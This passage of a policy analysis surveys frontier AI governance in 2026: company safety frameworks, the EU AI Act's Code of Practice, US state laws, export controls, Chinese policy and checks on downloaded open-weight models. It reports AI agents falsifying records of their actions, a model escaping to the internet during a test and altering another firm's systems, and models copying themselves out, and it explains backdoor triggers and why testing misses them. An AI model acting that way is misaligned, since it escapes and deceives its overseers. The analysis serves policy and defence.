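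The companies were weakest at defining how much risk they would accept, which the conditional rule depends on most. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many frameworks also say that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and an outsider cannot tell whether a company has broken such a promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%.

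The grades measure written promises, so a company with good practices scores badly if its document is vague, and a company can score well on detailed promises that it breaks. They also do not show whether a company's thresholds are sensible. These limits help explain why Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here but ranks below it in two other assessments, which also consider evidence such as safety research. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which predates the company's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

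The frameworks also cover few of the companies that publish strong open-weight models. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that made the promise in Seoul and had not kept it, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Z.ai has since written a framework with Concordia AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

### The European Union's AI Act

A legal duty has the advantage that a company cannot drop it when a competitor catches up. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the main provision of the EU's AI Act for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. Their providers must:

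- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties cover open-weight and closed models alike. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, calls for evaluating a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to help identify the models concerned. People who drafted the accompanying guidance said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties.

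That guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies.

#### What the Code requires

The Code requires signatories to define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities for each of four named dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. A signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin for incomplete elicitation and later improvements in the model.

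Several provisions address weaknesses in ordinary testing. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the Code suggests fine-tuning as one method. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories run a full assessment before release and lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training. They must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier any has reached so far, which gives them time to build the protection for it.

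The Code requires signatories to protect against, at a minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories must also protect against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. These requirements roughly match RAND's SL3, which should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. Signatories must consider other attackers they expect, but the minimum does not include protection against state-level attackers. The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with about a thousand times as much money.

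Signatories report their results to the EU's AI Office and must normally use independent outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code is more specific than most company frameworks, but each company still sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable.

#### When a stronger model is already public

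A signatory's duty to secure a model ends when the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. These two provisions pose a problem for any rule that ties protection to capabilities, because the duty can end while the model's capabilities stay the same.

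Ending the duty at publication is logical, since there is no longer a secret to keep, but it might tempt a company to publish a model to avoid the cost of guarding it. The Code limits this temptation by requiring the company to find the risks acceptable before release, with safeguards that suit the way it distributes the model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. A company that applied this strictly could publish a model only if it would stay below a dangerous tier even after an attacker retrained it. If the company misjudged the risk, the Code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling the model, but a recall cannot reach copies people have already downloaded.

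The exemption for weaker models raises harder questions. Suppose company A guards a model that solves 40% of a set of hard hacking tasks. Company B, which has not signed the Code, then publishes a model that solves 45% and is better in every other field too. The Code no longer requires company A to secure its model. The argument for the exemption is that a thief gains little by stealing A's model when a better one is free, so the money spent on securing it would do more good elsewhere.

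That argument depends on what "inferior" means, and the Code does not specify which abilities count. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on science questions but far lower on building exploits. A company that compared only science scores could wrongly treat its model as exempt even if that model was much better at hacking. The Code is stricter about skipping outside evaluation. A company can do so only if its model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the company knows the reference model well. The security exemption needs a similar condition for every dangerous field.

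The argument also covers only theft. An intruder might instead plant a backdoor in company A's model, which would endanger A's customers no matter what other models were available for download. The AI Act itself still requires adequate cybersecurity, so A could not safely abandon protection, but the Code would no longer specify what was adequate.

Another problem is that one company's decision changes the duties of all the others. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model, with little evaluation, that another would consider too dangerous to release. Under the exemption, the least cautious publisher sets the capability level below which nobody has to guard a model, much as small releases raise the baseline in a test of marginal risk. The difference is that keeping the duty in force would not undo the first release and would mostly protect a secret that no longer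 mattered.

The exemption is therefore defensible for protections against theft, if the public model is at least as strong in every dangerous field, but not for protections against sabotage. It also shows that rules on weight security can restrict access to a particular ability only briefly. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, so guarding any one model against theft may lose most of its purpose within a year, though the developer's newer models still need protection.

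### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most advanced AI models, which they call frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That much training would take roughly 70 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, and would cost about $140 million at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged. All three laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

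| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

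Each law requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains its capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, and how it secures unreleased weights. The laws do not set the thresholds or a minimum level of security, but California and New York penalise a developer that does not follow its own framework. This makes clear promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that commits to two-person approval for every copy of its weights can be penalised for breaking that rule, while a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate" controls.

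The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. New York's original law allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also introduced the revenue limit, to bring the law closer to California's.

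#### Which incidents developers must report

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. In both states, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under these two laws, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. This gap is serious because a warning is most useful before anyone uses the stolen model. California's whistleblower protections use a definition that also covers theft resulting in property damage, but this does not widen the developer's duty to report.

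Even the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. No deaths or injuries followed, and the known damage was far below California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage. The most relevant clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Some of the agents had falsified records of their actions, but the clause also requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

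The California and New York laws handle comparisons with existing information better than the EU's exemption does. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a downloadable model gives the same one. This prevents one release from lowering the standard for the next where information is concerned, but it helps less with hacking, where the danger lies mainly in what a model can do.

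#### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual compliance audits, which the other two states do not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to conduct them. The auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflict of interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

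An audit of this kind could show whether a company did what it promised, which Stelling and colleagues could not judge from documents, but not necessarily whether the promise was strong enough. The duty to publish a framework starts only in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so the first audits are more than a year away.

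According to Crowell & Moring, the three laws apply to nearly every major frontier developer in the world, because their models can be used in these states. The revenue limit still exempts many smaller companies from the main duties, even if they publish a powerful model. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that such companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that it might then have to legislate again.

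### How much testing a law may demand

A law that requires evaluations also has to limit them, because a thorough one can cost a great deal and delay a release. EU law already requires public measures to be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues apply this principle to AI evaluations as a test with three conditions:

- **Suitable:** The evaluation provides meaningful information about the risk.
- **Necessary:** No less burdensome evaluation would be equally effective.
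- **Balanced:** The burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* (2026) summarizes a study co-written by the company's chief executive. The study compares methods by effectiveness and burden, and rules out any method that is more burdensome than another without being more effective. The summary counts computing, development work and disruption to a release as burdens. The study's example is tests of how well models discover software flaws.

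An example with invented figures shows how this works. Each method is a way to find out whether a model has dangerous hacking skills.

| Method | Cost | Dangerous skills it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Short question set | $10,000 | 30% |
| Long question set | $150,000 | 40% |
| Hacking tasks | $100,000 | 60% |
| Hacking tasks after fine-tuning | $1 million | 80% |

A regulator could not justify requiring the long question set, because the hacking tasks cost less and reveal more. The fine-tuned version passes the necessity test, since nothing cheaper is as effective. Whether it is balanced depends on what the extra 20 points are worth. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous skill later, it can still add filters or withdraw the model, so spending $900,000 more may be excessive. A developer that plans to publish the weights will not have those options after release, so the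 same evaluation may be well worth the money.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the figures in the last column, because testers can count the dangerous skills that a method finds but not those that every method misses. Regulators will therefore have to rely on judgement, and EU law gives them some discretion in complex cases, according to Mougan and colleagues. Their approach is most useful for rejecting plainly wasteful tests. It can't by itself show how much testing is enough, and evaluation companies such as Irregular have a commercial interest in the answer.

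### What authorities have enforced

By December 2026, only the EU and California could enforce the rules described here. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers include demanding information, accessing models and ordering recalls. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026.

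No penalty under either law appears to have become public. This is weak evidence of how well companies have complied, partly because the Commission has had its powers for only a few months. California also keeps incident reports confidential, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce yearly summaries, which will omit company names, until 2027.

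## Government control of models that are public or made abroad

The European Commission and California can penalise developers that offer their models to people in their jurisdictions. A government has less power over a foreign developer that only publishes a model online, and very little over copies that people have already downloaded. The requirements a government can impose depend on where the developer is and whether the weights are public.

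| | Weights still private | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic developer | Tests before release, protection of the weights, limits on foreign customers | Penalties for the developer, an end to official downloads |
| Foreign developer | Conditions for selling in the country, limits on the chips it can buy or rent | Rules for domestic hosting companies, public bodies and infrastructure operators |

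Only the developer's own government can reliably require a test before a model is published. The United States has set up a review of this kind, but it reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

### The voluntary American review

President Trump ordered a prerelease review of frontier AI models on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) explains that Trump gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury Department 60 days to define "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The order forbids officials from turning the review into a mandatory licence.

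The administration finalised the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but kept the text private. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who described it to journalists. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covers closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art hacking ability. That probably includes the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. The framework exempts open-weight models from American companies.

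Ramkumar's sources thought developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art. A threshold defined this way also rises whenever a stronger model appears, so a model that would have needed a review in August could fall below it by December without becoming any less dangerous.

The government still had not published the framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. It also notes that the White House largely left open-source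 developers out of its preview of the rules.

Outsiders cannot learn much from the test results either. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that CAISI, the government centre that assessed GLM-5.2, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others hope that closer ties will bring the centre more money. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head.

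In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. CAISI took a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Participation in the review was still voluntary in mid-November, and the framework appears to have stayed private into December. Two members of Congress want to make reviews compulsory through the American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the NSA missed the deadline, developers could release the model.

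The administration is also relying on a voluntary accord with six companies. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set up minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, are among the six. But the announced controls are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems unexpectedly, and a company cannot apply them to copies that other people run.

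### Should open-weight models be exempt?

Some administration officials had suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, which Lawfare describes as a warning against broad restrictions on open models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome because people who run their own models need chips.

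Supporters of open models mainly argue that restrictions would help China. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a leading model or afford to rely entirely on closed ones, so they will adapt open models. If American developers stopped publishing theirs, these users would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese developers would keep improving them.

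Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, claims that open weights discourage companies from investing in better models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free models are little threat to investment if customers still pay for the strongest closed ones, and that if customers stop paying, the extra quality was not worth the price. The article, on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics, recommends keeping both open and closed models available so that defensive AI tools spread widely. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions a greater risk than open models.

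MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign won too many concessions. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks that is no reason to exempt it from the tests.

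Most of the arguments for the exemption are arguments against bans, not against a voluntary test lasting up to 30 days. Supporters could answer that the review isn't really voluntary, a point MacCarthy himself makes, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The review might then cause delays that are harder on a small developer than on a large one. That is a real drawback, but the government could reduce it by publishing clear criteria and deadlines, without exempting any kind of model.

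Another objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that closed models can also lose their safeguards, for example through fine-tuning. This reply is weak because the provider of a closed model can inspect customers' training data and close their accounts. A better reply is that the American review reportedly measures hacking ability, which remains after users remove the safeguards and which the developer cannot withdraw once the model is published.

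The exemption is therefore hard to defend on security grounds. It may still do little immediate harm, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to an American review. It will do more harm if American companies catch up, which many supporters of the exemption want.

### Export controls on weights

Under export controls, companies need a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Biden administration extended these controls to model weights on January 13, 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the rule covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights.

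The exclusion was practical, since officials cannot license access to a file that anyone can download. But it left out the models that are hardest to control, and a developer could in principle avoid the licence requirement by publishing a model's weights. Officials never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not do so, and it formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

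The government has since used export controls against a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic later released newer Fable models to the public.

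No government could do this to Kimi K3, because its users do not depend on Moonshot AI's servers. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for published models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence to download the weights would be a poor choice because developers would have to check every user's identity, which another article in Just Security says would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Governments have more influence over the equipment and organisations that developers and users depend on.

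#### Chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. In November 2026, it extended the requirement to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it suspects that buyers there may pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for American-owned buyers if the exporter reports the transaction.

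Buyers can evade these rules through smuggling and front companies, and Chinese developers can switch to Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. The article also cites a report that a chip shortage forced Zhipu (Z.ai) to delay releases. The controls may therefore be slowing some Chinese developers, but American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any slowdown is due to chips.

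Chip controls mostly affect models that nobody has trained yet, because running a finished model takes so few chips that export officials are unlikely to notice them.

#### Cloud computing

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they seemed able to rent time on them in other countries. Demand in Southeast Asia rose sharply as a result. BIS tried to end this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or any of 22 other countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

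The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips. Its practical effect depends on what the customer wants to do with them:

- **Running a model:** Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so 750 chips are enough for 23 such installations.
- **Training a model:** 750 chips × 8,760 hours = 6.6 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, so 750 chips could carry out about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year.

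The second figure is just below the 10^25 operations that the European Union uses to help identify the most capable models. The rule could therefore hinder the training of leading models, but it hardly affects the use of models that are already trained.

Data centres outside the United States have a reason to comply because they want more American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. A Chinese company might try to evade the rule by renting through an intermediary or by renting fewer than 750 chips at each of several data centres. But data centres that share a workload count as one, so splitting a single large training run among them would still break the rule.

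The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted that it already had the authority. BIS now claims that its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

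None of these measures covers a criminal group in a country that isn't on the list. Cloud companies could check all customers for signs of misuse, but the new rule concerns only who owns the customer.

#### Hosting platforms

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites or run them through large cloud companies. MacCarthy argues that an American ban on a model that had failed its safety tests could apply to Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people would still find copies, but he expects the model would become as unattractive to ordinary companies as anything else sold on the dark web. He compares the objection that criminals would ignore a ban to a familiar argument against gun control.

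The comparison with guns is only partly right, because each new gun has to be made, whereas everybody can get a model from one surviving copy. Meta's LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, which has no central owner that a government could order to take it down. MacCarthy also quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American users because others would download the model abroad.

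Both may be right, because they concern different users. A ban could keep a dangerous model out of ordinary businesses and make it harder for amateurs to find without stopping a foreign intelligence service or an organised criminal group. It would probably work best in the first hours after the model was published, when few people had a copy.

Platforms would also have trouble recognising the banned model. They could compare an uploaded file's checksum with that of the original, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the checksum. An article in War on the Rocks warns that strict screening could push developers towards less regulated sites, including Chinese ones that do not screen models. Its more modest aim is to make it harder for casual attackers to upload tampered models.

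#### Government purchasing and critical infrastructure

A government has the most control over what it buys. The Department of Homeland Security has banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, in an order that became public in October 2026. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced that month, would bar all Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

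Suppliers can violate such a ban, sometimes unknowingly, because a product can contain a Chinese model under another name. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. An agency that buys software from a third company may not know which model the software uses. The ban therefore depends on suppliers knowing and disclosing where their models came from.

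Critical infrastructure is harder to control because private companies and local authorities run much of it. The federal government could attach conditions to grants or use its powers over particular industries. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists proposals to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in infrastructure and to stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

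### The House report on Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published those proposals in a report on November 20, 2026. Their committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers and security executives.

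Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. Both companies and Anysphere, which now belongs to SpaceX, said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren (2026) says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an online service, but notes that the committees did not calculate the cost of running a model on one's own machines. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

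The main usage figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the American token requests it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because it leaves out companies that run them privately. It could also overstate their share of all American AI use because it omits customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

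The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model can be easier to replace than a radio mast if a company can send its requests to another model, but it can be harder to find if it is built into other products.

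#### The security evidence

Uren supports the report's main recommendation but calls its account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees say that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, which he thinks is probably true of any AI system. He finds it reassuring that DoorDash already treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

His criticism applies best to the risk that a model will harm the company using it, for example through hidden behaviour. The committees have stronger evidence that people can use these models to attack others. They cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also cite public reports that someone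 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions.

The chairmen conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. However, a five-month lag is close to six months and falls within the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months for leading open-weight models. The finding confirms that the lag is short, but not that it has disappeared.

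The strongest evidence also does little to support the proposed bans. Keeping Chinese models out of American agencies would not have hindered an attacker in South Korea. The bans make more sense as protection against hidden behaviour and dependence on foreign suppliers, though public evidence on hidden behaviour is limited.

#### Building an American alternative

The committees make 12 recommendations. Uren's favourite is a national programme for American open-weight models, which would give developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Federal agencies would create demand by becoming customers.

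Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a similar proposal with more emphasis on safety. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Closed developers could also sell the right to distill their models. Hedlin thinks the United States would have more credibility in negotiating safety rules with China if it had strong open-weight models of its own that the rules would apply to.

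A good American model could reduce legitimate users' dependence on China. It would do less to stop attackers, who can use whichever published model helps them most. The plan could increase the danger if the new models were better at hacking than existing ones, because no safeguard built into weights has yet withstood determined retraining. Hedlin's safety standards would have to include a worst-case evaluation before publication, which the current American review does not require for open-weight models.

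### China's changing policy

China's government encourages developers to publish weights and has directed them to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights benefit China by helping to make up for its shortage of computing power and giving its chipmakers common models to design for. Low prices also speed up adoption abroad. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US congressional commission USCC, describes how wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users.

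Chinese officials are nevertheless becoming more cautious about the most capable models. Cheung and Wang see them moving towards three tiers:

- **Basic capabilities:** Developers may publish them freely.
- **Frontier capabilities:** Developers must pass a security review first.
- **The most sensitive models:** Developers may offer them only within China.

They inferred this from official signals in August 2026, and Beijing had not yet made it law. If Beijing does, China will require a security review for leading open-weight models, which the American review exempts.

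In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Models it considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that several developers have already become more careful:

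- Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.
- Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August.

These measures take effect before the weights leave the developer, a stage at which foreign governments cannot intervene. They are also in China's interest, because attackers could use a published model against Chinese networks too. Another reason, according to Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, is that Beijing increasingly regards hacking ability as a strategic asset it wants to control. A policy with that motive might keep dangerous models from foreign criminals while leaving them available to the Chinese state.

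It is unclear how much hacking skill developers have removed. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that taking attack material out of the training data is a good compromise but does not eliminate the risk. Fine-tuning could restore some of the missing skill. To find out how much, testers would have to train Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how much the models' scores rise.

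## Protecting the organisations that run downloaded models

An organisation that runs a downloaded model takes on security work that the developer would do for a closed model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, attack tests and the enforcement of usage rules among the tasks for anyone who runs GLM-5.2. Banning Chinese models from government would not remove this work, because downloaded American models require it too.

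The organisation faces three main threats. Someone may have altered the model file or put a malicious program in it. Someone may have trained a hidden behaviour into the model. Or a sound model may act on text that an attacker wrote, which is known as agent hijacking. These threats need different checks, and a model that passes one check can fail the others.

### Checking the file

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that is very hard to forge. A common method, SHA-256, produces a hash of 64 characters, which changes completely if a single weight changes. The developer publishes the hash of its model, and the organisation calculates the hash of its copy. If the two hashes match, the organisation can be confident that it has the published file, because nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

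However, a match doesn't show that the published model is safe. Suppose a developer publishes a harmless model A and a model B into which it has trained a backdoor. A company then checks four downloads against the developer's hashes:

| Downloaded file | Does the hash match? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as published | Yes | Yes |
| Model A after a download site added a backdoor | No | No |
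| Model B as published | Yes | No |
| Model A after a third party compressed it without harming it | No | Yes |

The check catches the altered copy of A but accepts B. It also cannot verify the compressed copy, and many people run compressed or fine-tuned versions. They can compare such a version with a hash from whoever made it, but then they have to trust that person as well as the original developer.

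The hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control, since someone who breaks into a download page can replace both the model and its hash. A digital signature makes this attack harder. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the attacker would have to steal the private key too.

Many older models use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer carries out as soon as someone loads the file. A malicious file could therefore steal passwords before anyone uses the model. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. But some models come with extra code, for example because their network has an unusual layout. A safe format for the weights doesn't protect against that code, so someone has to review it before it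 runs.

Reviewers and automatic scanners can miss a malicious program, so an organisation should first load a new model on an isolated machine with no internet access, passwords or customer data. Isolation limits the damage such a program can do, but only until the organisation connects the model to its real systems.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A genuine file in a safe format can still contain a model that behaves badly because of its training. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that, in one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of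 its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so the tendency came from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's service.

CAISI could find this tendency because it knew which subjects to ask about. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* describes 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Testers looking for a backdoor usually don't know what to ask about, because only the person who made it knows the trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences (50,000³), and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years. Testers can try likely triggers first, such as their own company's name, but a clean result rules out triggers only among the inputs they tried.

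Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, but the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can yet read from them everything the model will do. If someone has modified a known model, comparing its weights with the original's shows where they differ but not what the changes do. Further training on clean data might weaken a backdoor, but an organisation that doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone.

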